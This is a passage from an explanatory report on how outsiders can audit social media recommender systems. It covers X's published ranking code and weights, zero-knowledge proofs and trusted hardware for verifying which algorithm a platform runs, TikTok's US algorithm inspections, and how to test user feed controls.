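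Another post could narrow the range. Suppose post C, a photo of a puppy, has a 24% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while B's chances are 4% and 3%. C ranks below B only if a reply counts for more than ten likes, so a weight of 4 would put C first and 27 would put B first. With enough suitable posts, an auditor who knew the predictions could estimate the weight closely.

But outsiders don't know the predictions. If the model predicted twice the chance of a reply for both A and B, and the operator halved the weight on replies, every score would stay the same, and outsiders could not distinguish the two systems however many rankings they collected.

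Earlier and later stages of the system add to the uncertainty. Post A might be missing because candidate generation left it out, a filter removed it, or re-ranking separated it from a similar photo. In any case like this, B could appear first even if the system gave replies no weight.

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how complicated this can become, using a film recommender that collects candidates from nine sources. *Mary Poppins* narrowly missed one user's top ten. Switching off one source, which had never suggested the film, made no difference. But once the researchers had switched off three other sources, switching that one off too moved *Mary Poppins* to sixth place, because it had been supporting rival films. Two systems can also show users almost the same things for different reasons. When the researchers compared versions of the system that gave different results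 in at most 2.4% of cases, the sets of sources responsible for leaving a film or product out still differed by between 21% and 54%.

Comparing posts with identical text rules out wording as the reason a feed treats them differently. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) does this for 250 feeds on Bluesky, a network where independent operators run their own feeds. In 33% of 64,853 sets of identical posts, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Feeds were more likely to leave out copies by authors they had never shown before, and none of the 304 post features the researchers checked explained the gap. Either a rule favouring familiar authors or a model that predicted more likes for them would produce this pattern. A comparison of conservative and liberal posts would be ambiguous in the same way.

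Research on inferring goals from behaviour has found similar limits. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies programs that try to infer a decision-maker's reward function, the formula it is maximising, from its choices. Several formulas can often fit the choices equally well, even with unlimited data. This is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. Whether a reply counts for 4 or 27 makes no difference when predicting the order of A and B, but it does when predicting what will happen to the puppy post.

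A recommender may also be bad at pursuing its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer a person's goals from behaviour without assuming something about how the person makes decisions. The same applies to recommenders. A feed full of quarrels could come from a recommender that is good at maximising replies or one that is bad at maximising satisfaction.

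*Why am I seeing this?* (2025) compares several known recommenders to find which one best fits the behaviour on a network. This can rule out poor candidates, but a company's real formula may not be among those tested.

### Which claims outsiders can test

Outsiders can best test claims about what a particular kind of user will or won't see, such as "We do not promote gambling to minors", if the company says what counts as promotion. Researchers can set up accounts that declare an age of 15, give them ordinary interests and count the gambling videos the platform recommends. A single one would disprove a claim that this never happens.

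If auditors find no gambling videos in the recommendations they collect, they can only say that such videos are rare. For example, if one recommendation in 1,000 were a gambling video, an auditor would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent recommendations. Real recommendations aren't independent, since an account that skips one gambling video may get fewer later, so 3,000 from one account are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent ones would be.

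Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested a real rule of this kind, the European Union's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. They ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair made up of a minor and an adult with the same interests. Of the 7,095 videos they collected, 1,346 contained advertising. The ads that TikTok sells showed no sign of being matched to the minors' interests, which is consistent with the ban. But promotional posts by influencers and brands were matched to those interests, five to eight times more strongly than TikTok's own ads were matched to the adults'. The law counts only advertising that the platform is paid to promote, so TikTok could truthfully say it obeyed the ban while its feed directed other advertising at minors. With only three pairs, the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

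The claim "we optimise for satisfaction" is much harder to test. Outsiders can ask users whether they are satisfied, as several studies have, but the answers measure the feed's effect, not the company's objective. Users may be dissatisfied because a company that tries to maximise satisfaction predicts it badly, or satisfied with a feed from a company that cares only about retention. Neither the feed nor a survey can show whether the formula contains a term for satisfaction, or how much weight that term has.

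All these tests assume that the platform treats the auditor like anyone else. A platform that recognised an audit could show the test accounts a milder feed. Test accounts can be easy to recognise because they are new, act at regular intervals and often connect through rented servers. Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses and matched each account's internet address to its supposed home. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their study and 15 afterwards, and it banned accounts so quickly in Italy that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. Platforms have good reasons to detect automated accounts, such as stopping spam and propaganda. None of these studies reports that a platform showed auditors a special feed.

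A company would find it harder to deceive researchers who use browser extensions than those who use test accounts, because it would have to change what real users see. Donated data offer less protection than browser extensions because the company prepares the files. Researchers could compare test accounts with real users who have similar histories and treat a large difference as a warning, although people and programs behave differently enough to produce such a difference without any deception.

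## What the published code of X reveals and leaves out

Researchers who can't work out a formula from its rankings could read it if the operator published it. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommender, so it is the best available test of what outsiders can learn from published code. They can compare the coded objective with the company's stated goal, but they can learn less about the recommender's learned behaviour, which also depends on the training data.

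### Releases since 2023

Twitter first released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, with a blog post that promised "full transparency" about how its systems worked. Twitter's neural network predicted ten kinds of reaction to each of about 1,500 tweets. Twitter described the resulting score as a prediction of relevance, but said it trained the network to optimise for engagement in the form of likes, retweets and replies.

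The published code didn't include the weights. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that Twitter stored them separately because it changed them often, so it had to publish them separately. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the first set dated from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive, and Twitter soon replaced it. In the new set, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5, or 27 times that of a like. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, or 150 times that of a like.

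In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) saw no sign that the code was fake but called it "highly redacted". To understand the system, outsiders would also need the model's inputs, its parameters and the data. Even then they would have to test it, because it behaves differently for each user. Such tests require data, and Twitter had just raised the price of that data to $500,000 a year. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that releasing the code without the data was mostly "smoke and mirrors".

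People also misread what Twitter did release. Some said that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine, but Messing found that the code they cited belonged to Spaces, an audio product. Others noticed that the software recorded whether a tweet's author was Elon Musk, or was on a list of prominent Democrats or Republicans. These labels fed statistics that staff could use when testing new features. Messing points out that such statistics would be useful to a company that had secretly boosted Musk's tweets, but also to engineers worried about how a new feature would affect Musk's own experience. Twitter then deleted this code from the public version.

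After July 2023, the public code barely changed until September 2025, when one large update added Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository. X says in the documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Instead, a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, predicts reactions from what each user has liked, replied to and shared. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called this code "less transparent than one might initially assume". Outsiders can't read a preference that a model has learned the way they can read a written rule that favours someone's posts.

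Musk had promised monthly releases with notes for developers, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The next release came about four months later, on 15 May. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, describes the January code as readable but not runnable. The May update included a small trained model, so outsiders could run the ranking from start to finish, though it may not rank posts as the live model does. In July Musk pledged to publish all of X's code. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

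X published its working weights and filters on 13 August, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Updates have been frequent since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary from early December by an X user, Mick, describes several changes within the previous three weeks. X therefore missed its monthly schedule at first but has lately exceeded it.

### Following one reply through the 2025 code

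*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) is the most careful audit of this code, but it covers the September 2025 version, not the 2026 repository. That version has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in order, so Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it.

They also checked whether the software that assembles the feed ever calls a given piece of code. The repository still contained three systems from 2023 that nothing used any more. These leftover files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 code doesn't define, including ones for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts. Without this check, an auditor might have accused X of something it had stopped doing.

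Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four tiers:

- *Fully inspectable:* the release contains both the logic and the numbers.
- *Parameter-dependent:* the logic is there, but X sets the numbers elsewhere.
- *Interface only:* the code calls a model or service that X hasn't released.
- *Opaque:* the release contains nothing but a name.

As an example, they follow a reply by a paying subscriber, whose account has X's blue checkmark, as the recommender considers showing it to someone who doesn't follow the author:

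1. One service collects posts from about 35 sources outside the accounts the viewer follows. Settings that X keeps elsewhere determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies.
2. The recommender drops the reply if it is over 48 hours old, a duplicate or something the viewer has already seen. This step is fully inspectable.
3. Other services attach information, such as the author's checkmark, how well the post fits the viewer's interests and, if X has switched this on, labels from Grok. Outsiders can see the requests but not how the services produce the answers.
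4. An unreleased model called Navi predicts the probabilities of 15 reactions. The recommender multiplies these by weights that aren't in the release and adds them up. It then applies two discounts of 0.75, one because the viewer doesn't follow the author and one because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of the score. X may have changed both discounts in the live system.
5. If X has switched on the relevant filters, the recommender removes posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.
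6. The recommender combines the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules, at positions written in the code. One module, a video carousel, comes from a product that is missing from the release.

According to this code, the viewer will not see the reply in the main ranking if it is three days old. If it is an hour old, its chances of appearing there depend on Navi's predictions, the weights and perhaps Grok's labels, none of which outsiders have.

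Altogether, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, places where code in use depends on something X hasn't released:

| Part of the recommender | What is missing | What outsiders therefore can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Two ranking models; the live values of the weights | How X predicts reactions, and which ones it rewards |
| Information about accounts | Interest-similarity scores; details of the reputation calculation; the source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | How similarity and reputation affect ranking, and who gets these checkmarks |
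| Grok | The prompts and model; the label definitions; the topic codes | How a post earns a label |
| "Evergreen" content | The source of the list of posts; the source of the video index | Why some content gets extra routes into people's feeds |
| Video carousel | The whole product | How X chooses these videos |
| Switches | The live on/off settings | Which optional components are running |

The extra routes for evergreen content are off by default. If X has switched them on, a person or an automated system at the company is selecting content for wider distribution by unpublished criteria.

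### Thirty weights of zero

The missing weight values matter most for working out the objective. The 2025 code includes 30 weights, all set to a default of 0.0, which X replaces in the live system. With the defaults, every post gets the same score. The code shows which reactions X predicts but not how each one affects a post's score, so a feed designed to maximise replies and one designed to maximise bookmarks could run on the same code.

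The code limits each weight to a range. X can set 22 of the weights anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000. Three weights, including the one on reports, can't go above zero, and five weights on viewing time can't go below it. X would therefore have to change the code to reward posts for being reported, but most of the other weights could be either rewards or penalties.

X has since filled this gap, but in the other repository. Bekavac and Mayer had begun their audit before that repository appeared, and X's help pages still referred to the older one. The table compares the 2023 weights with those for August 2026, which come from Mick and from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide whose author also used AI to read the code:

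| Predicted reaction | 2023 weight | Relative to a like | August 2026 weight | Relative to a like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −148 | −43.2 | −86 |
| Report | −369 | −738 | −234 | −468 |

The new formula also gives copying a post's link 40 times the weight of a like, and adds 0.004 for each second the viewer is likely to spend looking at the post. In 2023 Narayanan welcomed the absence of such a viewing-time term, because people stare at trashy posts they would never share. Outsiders can now see that X has added one and that its weight is small, since a minute of viewing counts about half as much as a like that is certain to happen.

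A large weight doesn't necessarily mean X values a reaction highly. JOPR reports that, according to the code, rare reactions need larger weights to affect the score at all. Suppose people like 4% of the posts they see and reply to 0.2%. With the 2023 weights, likes would contribute 0.020 to an average score and replies 0.027. With the 2026 weights, replies would contribute only 0.010, half as much as likes, despite having ten times the weight. Outsiders therefore need the typical predictions as well as the weights to tell what the formula mainly rewards. The new model may also predict more or fewer replies than the old one did, so the fall in the reply weight from 27 to 10 times the like weight doesn't precisely measure how much X's priorities changed.

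JOPR points out that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts, which means it is wrong to conclude from them, as many people did, that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a one in 100,000 chance of reporting a post, the penalty is 234 × 0.00001, or about 0.002, which is about as much as a 0.5% chance of a like adds.

Outsiders can also use the weights to check what X's staff say. For example, Nikita Bier said that X multiplied the value of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts. The August code instead adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes it four times as large. It does this only if the two people follow each other and the post is neither a reply nor a repost. Bier may have been describing an earlier version, but anyone relying on his post would have overestimated the current bonus.

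This bonus can change which post comes first. In the earlier example, the holiday photo had a 10% chance of a like and 1% of a reply, and the complaint about cyclists had 4% and 3%. With the ordinary August weights, the complaint comes first, with a score of 0.17 to the photo's 0.10. If the photo comes from a mutual friend and the complaint from a stranger, the photo comes first, because its score rises to 0.25 and X multiplies the complaint's score by 0.75, which lowers it to 0.13.

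Nobody outside X could do this calculation for a real feed, because the probabilities come from the live model. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists that model's trained parameters among the things X withheld. Narayanan considers data much more important than code here, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

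The August code also shows how much X still decides by hand. After adding up the predictions, the recommender cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5% and that of the third to about 44%. It can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around the 15th or 16th place. It also pushes a post below all the others if the predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones. These rules don't contradict X's documentation, in which the company claims to have eliminated hand-made features and "most" heuristics.

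### What remains of the boosts for paying users

Twitter's 2023 code openly favoured paying users. It multiplied the scores of Blue subscribers' tweets by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. It also exempted these tweets from the usual rule that people see a stranger's tweet only if someone they follow has liked it or follows its author. Later that year Twitter added boosts of 1.1 and 1.3 for creators eligible to sell subscriptions.

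Narayanan warned that doubling a tweet's score doesn't double its reach. Suppose a subscriber's tweet would score 0.3 without the subscriber boost and 0.6 with it. If 20 rival tweets score 0.5, the boost lifts it above all of them, but if they score 0.7, it still ranks below them. Any extra viewers may then react to the tweet, which affects later predictions. Only Twitter could measure the total effect, by testing the feed with and without the boost.

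Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts were either gone from the 2025 code or in parts that no longer ran. However, the recommender still passes the ranking model information on whether an author has a blue checkmark. The model might have learned to raise scores for subscribers, lower them or ignore the checkmark. It could favour subscribers without anyone at X wanting it to, for instance if their posts drew more replies. The service that sends push notifications also still calls older code that puts subscribers' posts first by default. The documentation in the 2026 repository still lists verification status among the information that the recommender attaches to posts.

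X could show whether the checkmark affects ranking by scoring the same posts with and without it and publishing the differences. The answer could have legal consequences, because a European consumer organisation argues that posts with paid-for reach should carry an advertising label. The EU has fined X partly over the checkmark's design, but that decision didn't concern ranking.

### Labels supplied by Grok

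If X has switched the feature on, the 2025 recommender attaches 13 pieces of information from Grok to every post, including whether the post is spam, "low quality" or "slop". These can affect the filters, the model's predictions and the adjustments to the score. The release doesn't define any of them, so outsiders can't check how often Grok mistakes a joke for spam, or whether it treats some dialects or opinions as low quality.

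A label's name is poor evidence of what the label covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer report that the "safety blocklist" of websites for Muse, Meta's AI agent, included the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. They base this on files that a third party posted online.

One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics. Consistent with that, Bekavac and Mayer found that no filter, adjustment or model input in the release uses it. This makes it less likely that the conservative tilt of X's feed comes from a rule in this code that promotes posts labelled as right-wing. The ranking model could still have learned from users' reactions to rank such posts higher. If X has switched on the relevant logging, it also records how many left- and right-leaning posts it shows each user, but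 the release doesn't reveal what it does with those counts.

Publishing Grok's prompts would help auditors but wouldn't let them reproduce its decisions exactly, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run. Auditors would also need the labels from the first run, which X stores.

Grok's labels may now affect the coded objective. Mick reports that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, the ranking ignores predicted replies to a post with the reply label. For a mutual friend's post, this removes a term with a weight of 20. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick can't confirm that the rule is active but thinks it probably is.

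Such a rule could make the feed less quarrelsome, but much depends on which posts Grok applies it to. A doctor who asks "What were your first symptoms?" and a spammer who writes "Reply YES if you agree" both want replies. X has published the software that runs such classifiers, but the guide to the August release lists their prompts as missing.

### The case for publishing and the case for withholding

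When Musk released the code in 2023, he said anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In 2026 he added that people could watch X struggle to improve a "dumb" algorithm, and that no other social media company allowed this. In the documentation of the older repository, X also invites outsiders to suggest improvements.

Nobody can predict a user's feed without the live model, so Musk's first claim was too strong. But publishing the code has had some of the benefits he promised. It revealed that subscribers' ordinary tweets got a boost, which the company's page about subscriptions didn't mention, and it has let outsiders follow changes to the weights since August.

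Twitter, quoted by Social Media Today, said it left some code out to protect users' safety and privacy and to guard against "bad actors". Companies also treat ranking formulas as trade secrets. Each reason justifies some omissions better than others. Privacy is a good reason to withhold a model trained on people's behaviour, and Narayanan thinks operators generally can't release such models. But privacy doesn't justify withholding a table of weights or the definition of "slop".

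The risk of people gaming the system is most serious for moderation. If X announced that it hides posts with a spam score above 0.8, a spammer could edit a post until it scored 0.79. X blanked out several such cutoffs in its August release. Weights are harder to exploit because they multiply predictions. A creator who learns that link copying has a high weight still has to write a post whose link people are likely to copy, or trick the model into predicting that they will. NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's plan to open source the twitter algorithm won't solve anything* notes, though, that people may find subtle ways to exploit a machine-learning system.

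Some people are certainly trying to game the formula, since Mick's commentary is largely advice on how to write for it. X's labels for posts that fish for replies appeared three months after it published the weight on replies, but this is weak evidence that publication encouraged the practice, because people fished for replies long before that. Narayanan argues that gaming doesn't in principle justify secrecy, because operators can detect it and make their systems more resistant.

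X has weakened the trade-secret argument for withholding weights by publishing its own and continuing to update them. It evidently considers the risk acceptable. A larger platform with more to lose might disagree, and competitors could learn more from a trained model than from a few dozen weights.

### What further disclosure would answer

Bekavac and Mayer list what they would need from X, and most of it is not code:

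- The live settings would show which components run and, for the older repository, which reactions its formula rewarded.
- Scores for matched posts that differ only in the author's checkmark would show how much the model favours subscribers. Similar pairs could test whether it favours one party or Musk.
- Grok's prompts, label definitions and error rates, with a sample of stored labels, would show which posts lose reach and how often by mistake.
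- The criteria for evergreen content would show what X has chosen to distribute more widely.
- A list of the code in use would spare auditors from investigating abandoned features.
- Versions released in step with the live system would show when each change took effect.

Dated versions would especially help researchers who study feeds from the outside. For example, if X cut the weight on replies on a known day, these researchers could compare the same users' feeds before and after to test for the cycle that Epstein and colleagues suspected.

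They could already try this with "not interested", whose weight X changed four times between August and early December, from −43.2 to −55.72. They would also have to watch the other weights. The weight on likes rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" now offsets 79 likes, down from 86 in August. Mick describes the latest change as making "not interested" a heavier penalty, which is true compared with the week before. The comparison would also work only if X actually uses the published weights, which Musk has promised to let third parties check, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

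## Proving that the published algorithm is the one in use

If X published a reply weight of 5 but used 8, its public repository would look the same as if it used 5. Outsiders can't easily catch this by running the published program and comparing the results with a real feed. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) explains that its researchers couldn't rank posts with X's older public code because the code relies on private user data and X left out the top-level files for building the whole program. Even if X released everything, including the trained model, it could still run something else.

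An operator could close this gap with a mathematical proof, with special hardware, or by letting an inspector see the system.

### Committing to a model without revealing it

The mathematical method starts with a commitment, which fixes the operator's choice of model without revealing it. The operator puts the file containing its model through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string, so the operator can't swap models later without being caught. Nobody can work back from the string to the model either. If the file is only a short table of ranking weights, an outsider could try likely values until one matched, so the operator adds secret random characters before hashing.

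A zero-knowledge proof then convinces people that a statement about the hidden file is true, without revealing anything else about it. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a citizen who proves that their income is below $30,000 without disclosing it. In general, the person making the proof shows that they know a secret *w* for which:

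*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

Here *C* is a computation that everyone can inspect, *x* is the public input and *y* is the public result. For a feed, *w* would be the model, *x* would include the commitment and the posts, and *y* would be the order of the posts. *C* must also hash *w* and compare the hash with the commitment. Otherwise the operator could use any model that gave the order it wanted.

The proof is quick to check because the operator's software encodes every step of the computation in polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the checker tests a random point from a vastly larger range, a false calculation will almost certainly fail the test.

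### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAudit that covers both a model's training and its later use:

1. The operator publishes commitments to its training data.
2. It uses public random numbers to fix the order in which the model learns from the data, so that it can't plant hidden behaviour by choosing the order itself.
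3. It trains the model and produces proofs that it carried out each update correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the finished model.
5. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program. The operator runs the program on the committed model and data, and publishes the answer with another proof.

Anyone can check the proofs, which reveal the model's general design and the answer to the question, but not the data or the model's weights.

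One of the audits tests whether a platform is suppressing a post. The operator scores the post and a random sample of others with the committed model, then proves what share of them the post beats. If it beats 90% of them but hardly anyone saw it, something other than the model may have held it back. A post that the model itself has learned to score badly would pass this audit. The number of posts to sample is:

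*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. For a margin of 5 percentage points and a 10% chance, *n* is 600. A margin of 1 point takes 25 times as many.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on a small film recommender, which they trained on 900,188 ratings by 6,040 people. They also tested image classifiers:

| Audit | What the operator proves | Cost |
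|---|---|---|
| A film's rank, to within 5 points | Scores for 600 films or samples | $0.42 |
| A film's rank, to within 1 point | Scores for 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Whether the training images resemble a copyright holder's work | Comparisons across a set of flower photographs | $108 |
| How different inputs or settings would change the recommendations | Two complete training runs | $8,456 |

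Proving a training step on one film rating took 3 to 24 seconds, and checking the proof took about 6 milliseconds. The proofs work with whole numbers, so the researchers had to round the model's decimals, and finer rounding made proving slower. When proving took about 10 seconds per rating, the recommender was as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way. For an image classifier, proving one step took from 48 seconds to five and a half minutes.

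The paper compares the $8,456 audit with the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company, which costs $13 million. However, at the paper's price of $1.286 an hour, $8,456 buys about nine months of one machine's time, and a large platform has a far bigger model and far more data. In September 2023 Daniel Kang, one of the paper's researchers, wrote that verifying Twitter's recommendation model took six hours, and introduced TensorPlonk, a new system meant to make this faster. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected a technique called folding, which exploits the repetition in training, to cut their own costs at least tenfold, but they hadn't implemented it.

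Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research still concerned single predictions, and much less covered training and data preparation. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci still thought that proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters required too much computation. X's ranking model is also a transformer, so the same problem would arise if the live version is large.

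An operator could keep costs down by proving only a sample of feeds. At the film audit's price of about $0.0007 per score, proving the ranking of 1,500 posts for one feed would cost about $1.05. Proving 100 million feeds would cost over $100 million, even with a model as small as the film recommender. Instead, the operator could commit to a record of every feed as it was served, and an auditor could then choose 300 at random to be proved, for about $315. If 1% of all feeds broke the rules, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor would probably miss a secret rule that affected one feed in a million, unless the affected users could demand proofs of their own feeds.

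### Hardware that reports which program it loaded

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. Bicakci proposes using one to assess grant applications. The funding agency wants to hide its scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their writing to the software, but applicants want evidence that the agency used the rules it declared. Feed operators face much the same conflict.

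Remote attestation provides evidence of which program a machine loaded. An auditor sends the machine a new random number. The processor hashes the program and settings it loaded at launch, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The auditor checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved program, and uses the random number to confirm that the report is new.

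This should take much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor runs the model as usual, without having to prove each multiplication. Bicakci notes that Microsoft already offers a language model on such hardware.

In return, auditors have to trust the manufacturer, the design of the chip and the list of approved programs. Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust. ZKAudit relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on secret numbers that more than 75 parties generated together, and it is secure if at least one of those parties was honest.

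Someone must also know which program a hash stands for. If the code is public, outsiders can build the program and hash it themselves, but X's older release lacks the files needed to build it. If the code is secret, an inspector has to read it and approve the hash. The hash covers only what the processor loaded at launch. X keeps many settings outside its code, so it could start the approved program and then supply a different reply weight. To prevent this, the program would have to include the weights it used in its signed output.

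### What a proof about one feed must cover

Consider the claim "this user's feed was ordered by the committed model with these weights". With X's August 2026 weights, the complaint about cyclists scores 0.17 and the holiday photo 0.10, so the complaint should come first. An operator could prove that calculation and still put the photo on top, if the proof left out any of the following:

| Part of the system | What the operator could do if the proof left it out |
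|---|---|
| Inputs | Give the model a false history, so that it predicts fewer replies to the complaint |
| Candidate pool | Drop the complaint before ranking begins |
| Filters | Label the complaint as spam |
| Later overrides | Move the photo up because of who posted it |
| Display | Show the user a different feed from the one in the proof |
| Date and audience | Use an old commitment, or give auditors one commitment and users another |

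Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that an auditor of Twitter would also need proof that the input data were valid and that the company had prepared them correctly. They suggest adding existing methods for proving that database queries and general computations were run correctly. In Bicakci's design, the hardware signs a single record that links the original application, the cleaned-up text, the program, the time and the result. For a feed, the record would link the user's history, the full list of candidates, the model, the weights and the final order. The user's phone could then compare that order with what appeared on the screen.

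Filters could require the most computation to prove. If X uses Grok's labels to remove posts, a complete zero-knowledge proof would have to cover a large language model as well as the ranking model. Secure hardware would be more practical for this.

Neither method can show that the operator's records are accurate. If an operator deleted some likes before committing to its database, every later proof would start from the altered version. Users could check their own likes but not other people's. ZKAudit doesn't protect against doctored training data either, so an operator could invent thousands of likes for one party's posts and then prove that it had trained the model correctly on them.

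A proof covering the whole system would still settle some disputes. In 2023, outsiders couldn't tell whether Elon Musk's tweets spread because of a special rule or because the model predicted they would get many replies. With such a proof, a special rule would have to be part of the committed program, where auditors could look for it.

But the proof would only show that the feed follows the coded objective. Facebook could have proved in 2018 that a five-word insult from a stranger earned nine points, but that would not have shown whether the insult deserved nine points or how people felt after reading it.

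### Who inspects TikTok's American algorithm

TikTok's American business relies on inspectors instead. A law passed in 2024 required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the business or face a ban, partly because Congress feared that China's government could manipulate what Americans see. In January 2026 a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over. It licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

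*TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, an announcement by Silver Lake, one of the main investors, sets out the safeguards. The venture will retrain the recommender on American users' data, keep the recommender in the cloud of Oracle, a US technology company, and continuously review the source code with Oracle's help. ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the venture. Oracle owns 15% and one of its executives sits on the board, so it isn't a disinterested inspector.

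Before the sale, TikTok had described a stricter role for Oracle. No code would run in the secure environment until Oracle had inspected it, and Oracle itself would compile the app and send it to the app stores. This serves much the same purpose as attestation, because nobody can substitute another version between the inspection and the release. TikTok (2025) added that Oracle and a group of "Independent Security Inspectors" had access to all its source code, including the recommendation algorithms. HaystackID, one of those inspectors, published *TikTok U.S. Data Security Names Independent Security Inspectors*, which describes continuous security testing of a platform with hundreds of thousands of small component programs. Such testing can find weaknesses that an intruder could exploit, but it isn't designed to determine which posts the ranking favours.

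The venture has disclosed little about how the inspections work now. In a letter of 29 May, the US senator Edward Markey (2026) asked whether the venture had finished reviewing ByteDance's original code. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official had earlier cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. Markey also raised the possibility of a malicious update disguised as an urgent security fix. The venture would have to either release it unreviewed or leave users exposed during the review. In a separate letter to Oracle, Markey wrote that the company had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing.

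Markey asked which models the venture would retrain, on what data and by when. Retraining changes what a model has learned, but not necessarily the rules used with it. If a filter written by ByteDance removed videos on some topic, a model retrained on American data would never rank them. Markey therefore also asked whether ByteDance licenses the software for candidate selection, filtering and moderation.

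Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it on its own or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. If so, Oracle has less power than TikTok's earlier plan gave it. The licence might show whether this is right, and Markey asked for a copy.

The government's role in checking the algorithm is also unclear. The House Republican Policy Committee, summarising President Trump's order approving the sale, lists close monitoring of software, algorithms and data flows among its conditions. In July 2026 Justice Department lawyers concluded that a ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied, and the White House budget director then lifted it (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). The lawyers' opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), relies on a letter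 from the venture's own general counsel, who described the retraining and outside cybersecurity audits. The opinion mentions no government inspection of the algorithm. The lawyers were mainly concerned with ownership and leaks of government data, so their conclusion is weak evidence about how TikTok ranks videos.

The public has little besides the venture's assurances to go on, though none of this shows that anyone is manipulating the American feed. Tech Policy Press' *Mandated TikTok transparency is needed to protect US users* calls for access for vetted researchers, modeled on European law, and an independent annual report on how separate the algorithm is from ByteDance. The venture could also publish a hash of the code that Oracle has approved and use secure hardware to show that its servers run that code. Oracle would still have to understand the code well enough to approve it. The Justice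 Department official who cited the three-year estimate doubted that any review could establish that TikTok would use its features only for benign commercial purposes.

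## Testing user controls and safety features, and what the law lets auditors see

Anyone with an account can use a platform's controls and see how the feed changes, whereas proving which algorithm is running takes the operator's cooperation. Platforms offer controls such as "not interested" or a reset, and they build other protections into the ranking itself. They usually make fairly specific promises about both. If a platform says that pressing a button will reduce dieting videos, for example, outsiders can count those videos to check whether the recommender's learned behaviour matches the operator's stated goal.

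### How to test a control

In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for its short videos. It lists the topics that the recommender associates with a user, who can then ask for more or less of each. To test it, researchers would first have to turn "less" into a number, such as the share of dieting videos among the first 200 recommendations in the following week. They would then find accounts that see many dieting videos, let chance decide which half ask for less, and record every feed before and after:

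effect = (after − before, for accounts that used the control) − (after − before, for the others)

Suppose they did this in late January, with these invented results:

| | Dieting videos, week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for less | 12% | 6% | −6 points |
| Did not ask | 12% | 8% | −4 points |

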